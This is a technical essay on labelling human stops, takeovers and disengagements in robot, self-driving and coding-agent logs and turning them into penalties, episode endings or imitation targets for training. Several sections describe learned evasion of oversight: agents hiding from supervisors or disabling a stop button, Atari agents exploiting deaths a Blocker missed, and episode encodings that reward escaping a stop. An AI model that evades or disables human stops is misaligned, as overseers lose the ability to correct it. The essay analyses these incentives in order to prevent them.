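The first two fields let the developer choose later which action to train the learner on. They matter most when a safeguard blocks a command before the robot moves, because its sensors then show only that it stood still. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) recommends recording such blocked attempts, along with human resets and any fixed fallback behaviour. The reason the episode ended determines whether the learner should count future reward as zero.

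The control field needs a start and end time for every takeover. Gao and colleagues recommend separating the autonomous, human-controlled and resumed parts of a run because people take over for different purposes. They write that protective withdrawals and demonstrations of how to recover a task "provide different learning signals". An operator who pulls the arm back from a passer-by shows where the arm should not be, but not how to finish the delivery, as an operator who re-grips a slipping cup does. If the log marks both only as "human in control", a policy that copies them learns to back away during ordinary tasks. Gao and colleagues also count a run as assisted even if the robot completes it alone after the takeover.

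Two robot experiments suggest that marking these parts makes a practical difference. *EgoRecovery* (2026) trains robots on recordings of people recovering from failures. The robot recovered in 85% of trials on average when the corrective part of each recording was marked and training included a target for the person's intent, compared with 71% when the same recordings were simply mixed into the training data. Removing the intent target lowered recovery to 65%, and removing the marks lowered it to 55%.

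The start of a takeover is a poor guide even to what the operator wants. *ROVE* (2026), a training method for humanoid robots from XPENG Robotics, has an operator in a motion-capture suit take over the robot's whole body, including the hands. Even highly skilled operators at first hesitated, pulled their hands back or spent time getting used to the robot's posture. *ROVE* therefore divides each run into the robot's own attempt, the operator's adaptation and the recovery, and applies the penalty for the failure at the end of the adaptation. HG-DAgger, which copies interventions unfiltered, did worse on both test tasks than the policy the robot started with. A log for such a robot should record both when the operator took over and when the operator began to make progress.

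### Why people step in

The Decoder's figures on why people interrupt Claude Code come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which sampled 500,000 interruptions from late 2025 and early 2026. The table's last column classifies each reason under the scheme above, as far as the short descriptions allow.

| Why people interrupted | Share | Probable label |
|---|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% | Mostly self-protective, since the task was going wrong |
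| The agent was slow, hanging or doing too much | 17% | Could be any of the three |
| They had enough help to go on alone | 7% | External |
| They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% | External |
| They changed the requirements | 5% | External |

The 17% group would be hard to train on because its label, though adequate for a survey of users, can mix all three kinds of stop. An agent may hang because a server failed, which is external, or because it got stuck in a loop, which harms its own task. An agent that does "too much" may have wasted ten minutes or edited somebody else's files.

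The listed reasons add up to 68%, and Anthropic notes that the list is not exhaustive. The smallest listed reason is 5%, so corrective stops could make up 3% of the total without appearing in the list. Claude read each interruption in context and grouped the reasons. The researchers then merged and renamed some groups, but privacy rules kept them from inspecting the underlying sessions.

How often people interrupt also varies with their experience. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted Claude Code in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in around 9%. Over the same range of experience, the share of sessions in which users let the agent run without approving each action rose from roughly 20% to more than 40%. Anthropic interprets this to mean that beginners approve actions in advance and seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users watch and step in.

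A beginner who refuses a dangerous command before it runs prevents the same harm as an expert who interrupts it, but only the expert's action appears in a log of interruptions. Developers should log refusals too, with the same fields. They should also be careful about using the number of stops to measure quality. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. This is good evidence of improvement because the success rate was measured separately. Without that measurement, the fall could equally have come from people paying less attention.

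Claude Code also pauses on its own, most often to offer a choice between approaches (35% of its pauses) and sometimes to ask for approval before acting (11%). On complex tasks, it pauses more often than people interrupt it. The trigger field should distinguish these pauses from stops, because nobody intervened.

For robots, the best data on why people step in come from a study by Teegavarapu and colleagues, whose eight participants tended to take over when progress stalled. The researchers also judged the quality of the corrections against a reference policy trained on the same task. The person's action was better than the robot's in 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, depending on the participant. After a correction, the goal was on average 3.16 times as many steps away as after the best available action, compared with 1.91 times for demonstrations. In 30.1% of takeovers, the robot was further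 from the goal at the end than at the start.

Discarding takeovers with negative progress as bad data would be a mistake in any setting with bystanders. The reference policy measures only distance to the goal, and an operator who pulls a robot's arm back from a person moves it away from the goal. Such a filter would therefore remove protective withdrawals first. The study had no such cases because its robot was simulated and alone.

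A developer also cannot work out the reason for a stop from the robot's progress alone. Teegavarapu and colleagues built a model that predicts a takeover whenever recent progress falls below a threshold. On data not used to build it, the model predicted 61% of the interventions, but only 17.5% of its predictions were correct, compared with 8.4% for random guessing at the participants' actual intervention rate. Stalled progress partly explains when people intervene, but most of the timing remains unexplained.

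### Self-driving cars, where the law required a reason

California has the longest experience with making companies give reasons for stops. Since 2014 it has required companies that test self-driving cars to report *disengagements*, in which the car leaves autonomous mode because the technology failed or because somebody had to take over for safety. *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, in the California Code of Regulations, required each annual report to describe the facts behind the disengagements in plain language and to state whether the technology, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger initiated them.

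The rule did not distinguish stops by who was at risk. Its definition for driverless cars puts the safety of the vehicle, its occupants and the public in a single clause, so stopping to protect a bumper counts as the same kind of event as stopping to protect a cyclist.

The stated reasons gave little detail. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024) analysed the reports for 2022 and 2023. Human drivers initiated 86% of disengagements on average, some out of extra caution. Only 4% of reports gave distinct descriptions, and companies apparently reused stock phrases for the rest. Ward (2024), in *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles*, used software to group the 2023 descriptions by similarity and then assigned each group a cause by hand. This method can make the wording more consistent, but it cannot recover details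 missing from the reports. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that the public data do not identify the underlying cause of a failure, though the test logs could.

"Precaution" was a particularly unhelpful category because it suggests that nothing much was wrong, even when a crash soon followed. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) matched disengagement reports from 2015 to 2019 with crash records. The researchers had to create their own categories of cause because California prescribed no uniform terms. They attributed 19 (46%) of the disengagements that were followed by a crash to operator precaution.

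California dropped its disengagement reports in 2026. The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that they mixed precautionary and routine interventions with real failures and so "did not provide meaningful safety insights". The last reports covered more than 9 million test miles up to November 2025, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026). Under new rules, described in the California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026), companies testing cars had to report crashes from 28 April 2026 and were to start monthly reports on system failures, hard braking and immobilised driverless vehicles on 26 August. A takeover by a test driver now has to be reported only if it responds to a malfunction or degradation that keeps the system from driving reliably.

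That is a reasonable way to produce a public statistic, but a poor way to select training data. A car may pass too close to a cyclist because its policy is at fault, even though every component is working as designed. The driver's takeover would be a corrective intervention, but arguably not a response to a malfunction. A developer is better off keeping every stop and labelling the precautionary ones than excluding them during data collection.

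Companies can collect better reasons than the law demands. *Developing IncidentUI* (2023) describes a system at the chip maker Nvidia that blocks a test car from returning to autonomous mode until the operator completes a survey on why it disengaged. This guarantees an answer for every stop while the event is fresh. But an operator in a hurry may choose whichever answer is quickest to enter, so the form should have a "don't know" option that takes no longer than the others.

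### When the only label is a flag

Many robot logs contain only a flag that is true while a person has control, with no reason attached. *ValueFormer* (Sa, Stulov and Bhageria, 2026) uses such a flag from a two-armed robot station that assembles sandwiches. The aim was a network that could monitor the robot and raise an alert as soon as something went wrong.

The flag comes on late, because the operator needs time to notice a mistake and react. The researchers therefore marked the robot as failing from 1.5 seconds before the start of each takeover until 3 seconds after it. They excluded the frames from 5 to 1.5 seconds before the takeover from the detector's training, since nobody could tell which of them were already bad.

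They then compared a detector trained only on mistakes that people had marked by hand with one that also learned from the flags. On 24 held-out runs, adding the flags raised average precision from 0.38 to 0.82. Average precision is 1 when the detector ranks every failing frame above all others. At the same false-alarm rate, the share of mistakes detected before the operator reacted rose from 35% to 95%, and the median warning time increased from 1.2 to 2.4 seconds.

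These are large gains from data the station was already recording. But the correct answers for the test runs came from the same kind of flag, so, as Sa and colleagues point out, the precision score measures how well the detector matches operators' interventions, not how well it detects failure. At a sandwich station the two probably coincide, because operators nearly always take over to rescue a slice of lettuce or something similar. In a corridor with passers-by, the same detector would learn to predict stops for scuffed panels, near misses and the end of a shift, without distinguishing between them. If a developer then used its output as a penalty, the robot would learn to avoid whatever precedes a stop, which could include the presence of an attentive operator.

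### Cases that fit more than one row

People often have more than one reason for a stop. If the robot on the staircase leans too far forward while someone is standing below, a fall would damage the robot and injure the person. The log should list both as at risk. When someone is below, the corrective lesson about leaning must take priority, because if the system learned only a penalty, saving enough time could outweigh an injury. On an empty staircase, the self-protective lesson still applies.

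Every robot has an owner, so if damage to the owner's robot made a stop corrective, every self-protective stop would be corrective. The workable rule is to treat the robot as part of the system and its repair bill as a cost of the task, and to treat damage to anything else people own as harm to them. An exception is a robot that somebody depends on. If a robot is carrying medicine to a patient, an accident that disables it also endangers the patient.

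For a coding agent, the distinction is between harm to the work it was given and harm to anything else. Overwriting its own unfinished draft harms its task, while deleting a colleague's files in the same folder harms somebody else. The user's own files fall in between. One defensible rule is to count them as part of the task if the user handed them over for the job and can restore them, and otherwise as the user's property. Whatever rule the developer picks, labellers need it in writing before they start, or they will each apply a different one.

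Some stops turn out to be false alarms. For example, an operator stops an arm because they believe it will hit a passer-by, and video later shows that it would have missed by half a metre. The swing should not be labelled as forbidden, but the stop was still right because the operator acted sensibly on what they could see at the time. The log should keep the operator's reason unchanged and add the later finding as a separate entry.

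A reason that somebody gives after a stop may be unreliable, because by then the person knows how the event ended and may have an interest in how it looks. An operator who damaged a robot by stopping it badly has a motive to report that a bystander was in the way. For *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, Nordhoff and De Winter (2023) interviewed 103 users of Tesla's driving software about why they and the system disengage it. Interviews can reveal motives that sensors don't register, such as distrust, but they cannot establish the cause of one particular stop. If the log records who gave each reason and when, the developer can give more weight to an immediate reason that the sensor data support.

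When there isn't enough evidence to classify a stop, its label should be "unknown". Labelling all such stops "external" would discard any corrective ones among them, and labelling them all "corrective" would rule out much ordinary work.

### Labels assigned by a model

A large developer cannot have people read every log, so models increasingly do the sorting. *DRARL* (2025) sorts disengagements of self-driving cars before it retrains their policy. For each nearby object, it generates 1,000 possible futures from the object's past movement and checks whether the actual movement was extremely unlikely. In one scene with several parked and moving objects, it dismissed most of them and traced the disengagement to a car that had unexpectedly begun to overtake. If nothing unusual happened, it treats the disengagement as casual.

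The method recognised 2,221 of 2,400 casual frames, or 92.5%. This rose to 99.7% when the researchers assumed that only objects within 20 metres can cause a disengagement. The method also recognised 94.7% of the disengagements that were not due to a failure of the driving policy. It is better for sorting stops by cause than by who was at risk, since an overtaking car is equally surprising whether it could damage the car or injure a pedestrian.

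Other labelling tasks are harder. Sa and colleagues asked a general-purpose model, Gemma-4-26B, to judge when a failed sandwich-making episode had gone wrong. Its answers were off by an average of 21% of the episode's length, and the researchers considered errors above 10% too large to use.

Accuracy in the nineties sounds sufficient, but corrective stops are rare, and that changes what a label is worth. Suppose a log holds 1,000 stops, of which 30 are corrective, and a labeller is right 95% of the time on each kind. These are assumed figures, since nobody has published the real proportion. The labeller marks 28.5 of the 30 corrective stops correctly on average and misses 1.5. It also wrongly marks 5% of the other 970, which is 48.5. The probability that a stop marked corrective really is corrective is therefore

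(0.95 × 0.03) / (0.95 × 0.03 + 0.05 × 0.97) = 0.0285 / 0.077 ≈ 0.37

Only 37% of the corrective marks are correct. If the developer trained on them directly, the list of forbidden actions would contain 1.7 harmless actions for every harmful one. The labeller's test results might not reveal this problem, because on a test set with equal numbers of corrective and self-protective stops, 95% of its corrective marks would be correct.

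For 90% of the marks to be correct after a single pass, the labeller would have to be right on about 99.7% of the stops that are not corrective. Checking the 77 marked stops again is easier. A second labeller with the same accuracy and independent errors would raise the share of correct marks to about 92%, but it would also reject some real cases, raising the number of missed corrective stops from 1.5 to about 3. Two language models may well make the same mistakes, and the second pass would then help less. A person can read 77 records in a day or so, and this seems the better use of human time.

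### What each mistake costs

The mistakes differ in what they teach:

| The stop was | The label was | What the system may learn |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Self-protective | Hurting people is acceptable if the gain is large enough |
| Corrective | External | Nothing, so it repeats the harmful action |
| Self-protective | Corrective | To refuse useful risks to itself, such as stairs |
| Self-protective | External | Nothing, so it keeps damaging itself |
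| External | Self-protective | To avoid places where stops are common, like the yard in the rain |
| External | Corrective | To treat ordinary work as forbidden |

The first mistake is the most dangerous because it is hard to notice. A robot that has learned to weigh injuries against gains will behave well while little is at stake, but will risk an injury when the gain is large enough. By contrast, a robot that refuses to climb stairs annoys its users on the first day, so somebody investigates.

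In the example, the labeller makes 48.5 false alarms and 1.5 misses, or about 32 false alarms for each miss. If a missed corrective stop does less than 32 times the damage of a false alarm, the false alarms do more damage in total, even though each one is minor. The damage ratio is probably much higher than 32 for a robot among people, but it may be lower for a coding agent in an isolated test environment.

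If a labeller gives a probability instead of a yes or no, the developer can weigh the harm of a miss against the harm of a false alarm. If these harms are M and F, a stop should be marked as corrective when the probability that it was corrective exceeds F / (F + M). When M is 100 times F, that threshold is about 1%. A threshold this low would mark many harmless stops, so it makes sense mainly for choosing which records a person should read, where a false alarm takes only a few minutes of their time.

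Missed cases are hard to find afterwards. Of the 923 stops that the labeller did not mark, only 1.5 on average are corrective. A random check of 100 would find none of them about five times in six, and a developer could easily mistake that for proof that the labels are clean. It is more effective to check the unmarked stops where a person was close to the robot or where the agent had access to somebody else's data. This requires a log of who was nearby and what the agent could reach at each stop.

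## Turning a labelled stop into a training signal

A label records why a stop happened, but a learner works with rewards, episode ends and actions to copy. The developer has to decide how the label determines these, and the right choice for a robot that nearly walked off a ledge can be wrong for one that nearly hit somebody.

### Penalties

A penalty discourages an action without ruling it out. This suits self-protective stops, because the cost of damage to a robot can be weighed against the benefit of the action. If repairing a panel costs as much as ten minutes of work is worth, and one stop in five prevents such damage, each stop can carry a penalty worth two minutes of work. The robot will then take the risk only when it saves more than two minutes.

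No gain, however large, should outweigh harm to other people. Developers sometimes try to ensure this by making the penalty larger than all the reward the system could otherwise collect. Early research used such penalties without separating self-protective stops from corrective ones. *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) lists damage to the robot, to valuable goods and to people in a single sentence about why engineers step in. In its example, an agent moves around a grid with lava pits. When it tries to enter one, the human cancels the move and gives it a reward of −200 or less. The agent receives no sign that a person was involved, so it can't learn anything about people from the stop, whereas a robot with a camera would often see the operator.

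Abel and colleagues also work out how much protection a supervisor with imperfect knowledge can give. Suppose the supervisor's estimate of each action's value is never wrong by more than β. If they block every action that looks more than 2β worse than the best one, they never block the best action, and every action they allow is within 4β of it. With errors of up to 5 points, the robot could still take an action 20 points worse than the best one. A developer can accept that for scuffed panels. For corrective stops, the guarantee helps only if the values already include harm to others.

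### A person who blocks, then a network that blocks

In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues applied blocking and penalties to neural networks learning Atari games. For the first 4.5 hours of training, a person watched every frame of a slowed-down game. When the agent chose a catastrophic action, the person sent a safe action to the game instead and replaced the reward with a penalty. The researchers then trained an image classifier, the *Blocker*, to imitate the person's decisions. The Blocker took over the blocking and penalties for another 12 to 24 hours of training at normal speed.

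The researchers gave a car hitting pedestrians as their motivating example of a catastrophe, but the games contained no bystanders. In Road Runner, the catastrophe was the agent's own death on the first level. In Space Invaders, it was shooting the barriers that shielded the agent. In Pong, it was moving the paddle into a zone near the bottom of the screen that the researchers had declared off limits. Blocking a death or a shot at the barriers is self-protective. The Pong zone is the closest of the three to a corrective case, because entering it did the agent no harm in the game.

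Agents with oversight caused no catastrophes in Pong or Space Invaders, while agents without it caused more than 10,000 in each game. In Road Runner, deaths per frame fell from 0.005 to 0.0001.

Saunders and colleagues trained agents with a human blocker at first and then with only the penalty. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than the agents' highest score in an episode, so no score they achieved could offset a catastrophe. These agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents without oversight, but they never stopped causing them.

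In Pong, the researchers traced this to forgetting. Once an agent avoids the zone, it no longer receives the penalty, and further training gradually overwrites what it learned. Even the agent with a Blocker tried to enter the zone about once in 80 episodes. The attempts stopped only when the researchers froze the network and made it always take its most probable action. While the network was still learning, its probability of taking the forbidden action varied between one in a billion and three in ten, so a developer who froze it when that probability was high could deploy an agent that often breaks the rule.

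A large penalty therefore makes an action rare without ruling it out. For a corrective stop, the developer also needs a way to block the action that stays in place after training. Langlois and Everitt warn that a policy should not rely on overrides that exist only during training. The Blocker for Pong could serve as a permanent safeguard because it did not depend on the agent it was trained with. It stopped every attempt by several other agents, including one that the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the zone.

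The penalty can also be smaller than the developer intends. In Space Invaders, the learning algorithm clipped every reward to +1 or −1, so the penalty for a catastrophe could be no larger than the reward for one successful shot. Anyone who relies on a large penalty should first check whether the algorithm clips rewards.

In Road Runner, agents had discovered that dying at a precise moment let them repeat part of the first level, where they scored more than on the second. An early Blocker prevented the usual form of this trick, but after 16 million frames the agent began waiting in the top right corner of the screen for its pursuer to kill it, and the Blocker failed to recognise the danger there. The death rate rose almost to that of an agent without oversight. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the Blocker's 20,000 training frames, and the retrained Blocker cut the average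 death rate by a factor of 20.

The scheme penalised the agent when the Blocker intervened, but not when the agent died. A death that the Blocker missed led to more points without a penalty, so training favoured such deaths. Penalising the death itself, which the game already registers, would have removed that advantage.

The human labour is also hard to scale. Saunders and colleagues calculate it by multiplying the human time per frame by the number of frames per catastrophe and the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs as examples. For Pong, this was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about 4.4 hours. If the agent had been careful from the start, attempting a catastrophe only once in 100,000 frames, the same 120 examples would have taken about 110 days. Corrective stops are probably rare in most logs, so a developer training a blocker for them may need to stage dangerous situations in simulation.

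### Learning from the stops alone

The Atari agents had a game score to pursue as well as penalties to avoid. Many robot tasks have no such score, and *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) trains without one. The learner receives −1 for the last step before a person intervenes and 0 for every other step, so its only objective is to avoid interventions.

Luo and colleagues give the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car that copies the driver learns to brake at the last moment, while one that learns to avoid the intervention has a reason to slow down earlier. The second method doesn't need a skilled driver, as long as the driver steps in more often when the car is driving badly.

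The researchers tested this with simulated supervisors who could judge the task better than they could perform it. If a supervisor's own action looked better than the robot's by a set margin, the supervisor stepped in with a high probability, such as 95%. Otherwise, the Supervisor stepped in with the remaining probability, 5% in this example. One supervisor could make a simulated two-legged robot walk only about 20% as well as a reference policy. With that supervisor's interventions, RLIF scored 103, where 100 is the reference, while HG-DAgger, which copies the supervisor's actions, scored 12. With a human supervisor, a real robot arm learned in 20 minutes to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 mm.

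RLIF performed worse when interventions came at random. Its average score fell from 78 to 35 for rotating a pen with a simulated hand, and from 109 to 91 for a one-legged hopping robot. External stops, such as those caused by rain or a server crash, are random with respect to the robot's skill, so a developer using this method should remove the −1 from them.

The objective also rewards evasion, such as hiding from the supervisor or disabling the stop button. The experiments with simulated supervisors could not reveal this, because those supervisors were formulas that the robot could not influence.

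A system can also learn to avoid stops without learning the task. Pronovost and colleagues trained a spacecraft with RLIF, and it learned to stay away from the ground. They explain that if a supervisor stops every action except the best one, only the best policy avoids all stops, but if the supervisor stops only a few dangerous actions, many policies do, including useless ones. RLIF has no task reward to choose among these policies, and its algorithm favours whichever keeps its actions most varied.

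Their alternative, *Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning* (RIFT), chooses the policy closest to one that already knows something about the task. Developers can obtain this prior policy, π₀, by copying demonstrations. RIFT then looks for the policy π that maximises the expected value of

Σ γᵗ · [ −φ(sₜ, aₜ) − ω · KL(π(sₜ) ‖ π₀(sₜ)) ]

Here φ is the probability that the supervisor stops action a in situation s. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new policy's action probabilities have moved from the prior's, and is zero if they are identical. ω sets the weight given to this distance. The prior favours landing the spacecraft, so the KL term now penalises staying high above the ground.

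In tests with a supervisor that stopped clearly inferior actions, RIFT landed the spacecraft in 99% of flights, against 62% for RLIF. When each stop came 32 steps late, RIFT still succeeded in 99% and RLIF in 1%. When the supervisor missed 99% of the stops it should have made, RIFT succeeded in 95% and RLIF in 20%. False alarms hurt RIFT more, because each one ended the flight and the learner never saw what would have followed. At a false-alarm rate that would interrupt 99% of good flights, RIFT's success rate fell to 61%, about the same as RLIF's 59%.

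RIFT could also learn behaviour that its prior lacked. When the supervisor stopped descents at speeds the expert policy used, the spacecraft learned to approach more slowly than either the expert or the prior had. It sometimes circled back for a second attempt.

RIFT needs a prior with real knowledge of the task. Pronovost and colleagues built one that had learned only to avoid stops. It landed nearly half the time, and RIFT barely changed its success rate. All their supervisors were simulated, so nobody yet knows how well RIFT works with human ones.

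For corrective stops, the formula has a weakness that a single decision can show. With no later steps to consider, the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to

π₀(a) · exp(−φ(a) / ω)

Training reduces a harmful behaviour least when supervisors seldom notice it. Suppose the robot swings its arm in a crowded corridor half the time under the prior, and ω is 0.001, the value in most of the spacecraft experiments. If a supervisor stops every swing, the new policy practically never swings the arm. If the supervisor notices only one swing in 1,000, φ/ω is 1, and the robot still swings its arm 27% of the time.

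Staying close to the prior is also weak protection against evasion. If the prior disables the stop button once in a million times, a policy that always disables it incurs a penalty of ω · ln(1,000,000), or about 0.014, while each stop it avoids spares it a loss of up to 1. RIFT keeps the spacecraft from forgetting its task, but a developer should not expect it to protect the button.

### How the episode ends

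Even a stop with no penalty can teach avoidance if the log records the wrong kind of ending. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski et al., 2024), a software library for reinforcement learning, reserves termination for endings that depend on the situation the agent has reached, usually success or failure, and truncation for arbitrary cutoffs, typically a time limit. Termination sets future reward to zero, while truncation keeps the expected future reward.

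Towers and colleagues illustrate the difference with a race. If the finish line terminates the episode, a car can cross it in a way that would cause a crash a second later, because the episode ends before the crash. Truncating the episode at the finish line instead teaches the car to drive as though the race continued.

Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, give the corresponding update targets. A target is the number towards which the learner moves its estimate after a step that brought reward r and led to situation s′:

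Termination: r

Truncation: r + γ · V(s′)

V(s′) is the learner's current estimate of the value of s′. Pardo and colleagues recommend the truncation target whenever something other than the environment ends an episode early. A person pressing a button counts as something other than the environment if the developer treats the press as a change to the robot's action.

The walking robot receives a reward of 1 per step, and its estimated value of continuing is 100. Recording a stop as a termination gives a target of 1, while recording it as a truncation gives a target of 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100, so the stop carries no penalty.

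The table applies this to the robot that swings its arm at a passer-by. The penalty of 50 is arbitrary. The last column gives the reward the robot would gain by swinging its arm where nobody can stop it.

| Encoding | Target if somebody presses stop | Target if nobody does | Gain from escaping the stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Termination, no penalty | 1 | 100 | 99 |
| Truncation, no penalty | 100 | 100 | 0 |
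| Truncation, penalty of 50 for the press | 50 | 100 | 50 |
| Truncation, penalty of 50 for the swing | 50 | 50 | 0 |

Only the encoding in the last row discourages the swing without giving the robot a reason to escape the stop. To use it, the developer must also recognise swings that nobody stopped and give them the same penalty. The developer can train a classifier to do this using labelled stops as examples, much as the Blocker was trained on the person's decisions. When the classifier misses a swing, the encoding has the same effect as the one in the row above.

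Pronovost and colleagues showed how strongly termination can affect training. They set the penalty for a stop to zero, so training should have left the prior policy unchanged. When stops were recorded as terminations, the spacecraft still learned to avoid them, and its success rate collapsed. They explain that a policy can't collect any other reward after the episode ends, and that this loss outweighs everything else in the objective. They therefore record every stop as a truncation, which changes the target from −e to −e + γV(s′), where e is 1 for a stop. They ran the comparison in only one environment, but the update targets imply the same outcome wherever continuing has positive value.

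If carrying on has a negative value, termination has the opposite effect and gives the agent a reason to get itself stopped. Safe interruptibility rules this out too. For example, many tasks deduct 1 point per step to make the agent hurry. A robot that expects to lose another 40 points before it finishes would avoid that loss if a stop set the value of its future to zero.

Pardo and colleagues found that labelling the end of an episode correctly also improves ordinary learning. They trained a one-legged robot in episodes of only 200 steps. When the learner treated the cutoff as a truncation, the robot learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. In another experiment, they treated the time limit as a termination and told the robot how much time was left. The robot learned to throw itself forward at the last moment, because it would never experience the fall. A delivery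 robot with a clock and a fixed closing time could learn to be similarly careless if its log recorded each evening's shutdown as a termination.

Truncation relies on the learner's estimate of what would have happened next, and that estimate can be wrong. If operators always stop the robot at the edge of a staircase, the learner gets no data on falls from there. It may then give the edge the same value as any other place to walk, and truncation would make stepping up to it look harmless. A self-protective stop therefore needs a penalty for the risk as well as a truncation. If the robot falls and breaks, termination is correct, because it can earn no more reward.

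To use truncation, the developer needs a log that includes the last observation before the system halted, because the learner estimates V(s′) from that observation.

### Deleting the stopped runs

If stopped runs are left out of training, the system receives neither reward nor penalty for them, but whether leaving them out is neutral depends on what caused the stops.

Suppose a delivery robot can take a shortcut through a busy lobby or a slower route around the building. It tries the shortcut 100 times. On 30 trips, an operator stops it just before it hits somebody, and on the other 70 it delivers the package and earns a reward of 1. The slow route succeeds 90% of the time and never endangers anyone.

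| Treatment of the 30 stopped trips | Estimated success of the shortcut | Route the robot learns to take |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 70 of 70, or 100% | Shortcut |
| Counted as failures | 70 of 100, or 70% | Slow route |

Deletion has removed all the evidence against the shortcut. If the developer then withdraws the operator, about 30 trips in 100 will end in a collision.

Now suppose that the 30 stops were for fire drills, which interrupted trips regardless of how the robot was driving. The other 70 trips are a fair sample of normal trips on the shortcut, so 100% is the right estimate and 70% is too low. Because the data are the same in both cases, the developer needs the label to decide whether to count the stopped trips as failures or exclude them.

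El Mhamdi and colleagues' proof that deletion can be safe covers the fire drills but not the near-collisions. It requires that, for a given situation and action, the chance of an interruption does not depend on the outcome. The operator in the lobby violated this condition by pressing the button when a collision was about to happen.

Some stops that look external also violate the condition. If staff call robots in from the rain only when the yard gets slippery, the trips that remain in the data come from days with good grip. The robot would then overestimate how safe the yard is in wet weather.

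Deleting whole runs can also distort the mix of behaviour in the data. If a server crash has a 1% chance of ending a run in any given minute, about 90% of ten-minute runs finish but only 55% of one-hour runs do. A policy that copies the finished runs will be trained on too many short ones. It is usually better to keep the steps before an external stop and truncate the episode there.

Counting corrective stops as failures is better than deleting them, but it still treats harm as an ordinary failure to deliver. If the slow route succeeded only 60% of the time, the robot would prefer the shortcut, which succeeds 70% of the time, despite the near-collisions. With an additional penalty P for each near-collision, the shortcut is worth 0.7 − 0.3P, so the robot prefers the slow route once P exceeds one third. If the slow route succeeded only 10% of the time, P would have to exceed 2. The developer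 would need to know how bad the alternatives can get before setting the penalty. A rule against driving at people needs no such calculation, and the robot can refuse the job if neither route is acceptable.

### Copying what the person did

An operator's takeover, unlike a penalty or a deletion, can give the learner a better action to copy. This works best for self-protective stops, when the operator re-grips a slipping cup or steps the robot back from a ledge and then completes the task.

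Copying the operator's action in a corrective stop has the same problem as copying the braking driver. The robot can learn how to escape a situation it should not have entered, but it may learn nothing about avoiding it. For example, a robot that copies an operator pulling its arm back from a passer-by could learn to swing first and pull back afterwards. The developer can keep the withdrawal as an example of what to do when somebody is already too close, provided that training also penalises the swing.

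An automatic safeguard needs a rule for replacing a blocked action, and Saunders and colleagues describe two. With *fixed action replacement*, a person specifies the substitute in advance. With *action pruning*, the agent receives a penalty and has to choose again until the Blocker accepts its choice. The Blocker never rejects the action it rates least dangerous, so the agent always has at least one option. A robot that may only brake after a block is easier to check, but braking is the wrong response if the robot is standing in front of a fire exit.

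Simple imitation uses only the steps when the person had control. *MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025) also uses the steps when the person could have intervened and chose not to. In one example, a household robot moves quickly towards a jar at the edge of a countertop. The owner is more likely to step in if the jar is glass, because less can go wrong with a plastic one. The owner also has to guess what the robot is about to do, since robots do not normally announce their next movement.

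Korkmaz and Bıyık turn this into a formula. The person intervenes with probability

Φ( Q(s, a_h) − E[Q(s, a_r)] − c )

Q(s, a_h) is the value of what the person would do, E[Q(s, a_r)] is the value they expect from the robot's action, and c is the effort of intervening. The cumulative normal distribution, Φ, turns the result into a probability, so 0 becomes 50% and 2 becomes about 98%. Suppose c is 1 and the person's action is better by 3 with the glass jar and by 0.5 with the plastic one. They then step in 98% of the time for glass and 31% for plastic.

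Training adjusts two networks together, one for the policy and one for what the person expects of the robot. The training objective gives equal weight to predicting when the person steps in and reproducing what they do. After training, the robot runs on the policy alone.

A real robot using the method fit an eight-sided block through a matching hole with 80% success after four rounds of three supervised attempts each. Several imitation methods given the same amount of data hardly improved. In a separate study with ten people, the model predicted their interventions better than a plain neural network did.

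These results seem to conflict with those of Luo and colleagues, who found that RLIF, which learns from the timing of interventions, far outperformed imitation. RLIF was unreliable in Korkmaz and Bıyık's simulations, which used only a few supervised attempts, and they suspect it had too little data. RLIF has to discover a better action by trial and error, while *MILE* starts from the action the person took. A developer with a few dozen takeovers by competent operators should probably start with imitation. RLIF makes more sense where the robot can practise at length and its supervisors are poor at the task.

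*MILE* treats the absence of an intervention as evidence that the robot's action was nearly as good as the person's, so it depends heavily on somebody watching. If the operator was looking at a phone, the absence gives no such evidence, yet the formula uses the same effort c throughout. The developer should apply *MILE* only to stretches of the log when a supervisor was attentive, and should remove external stops, which the model would wrongly count as criticism. Korkmaz and Bıyık mention two further limits. The model includes only the current moment, whereas people often wait to see whether a robot will recover, and it assumes that people predict the robot accurately.

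The formula also puts every reason for intervening on one scale, so a broken jar and an injured child differ only in the size of the gap between two values. This is reasonable for predicting when people will step in, but the distinction between the two kinds of harm has to come from the labels.

### Recommended encodings

The table combines these findings. "Experiment" means someone has tested the encoding on a learning system, though mostly in simulation and never on a log sorted into the three kinds of stop. "Argument" means the recommendation follows from the update rules or from worked examples like those above.

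| Kind of stop | Encoding | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Self-protective | Penalty for the risky action, sized to the expected damage | Experiment for penalising stops (Luo and colleagues); argument for the size |
| Self-protective | Truncation if the stop prevented the damage, termination if the system broke and could not go on | Experiment for truncation (Pronovost and colleagues); argument for termination |
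| Self-protective | Training that stays close to a prior policy that knows the task | Experiment (Pronovost and colleagues) |
| Self-protective | Copying the person's recovery | Experiment (Korkmaz and Bıyık) |
| Corrective | A block on the harmful action that stays in place after training | Experiment in games without bystanders (Saunders and colleagues) |
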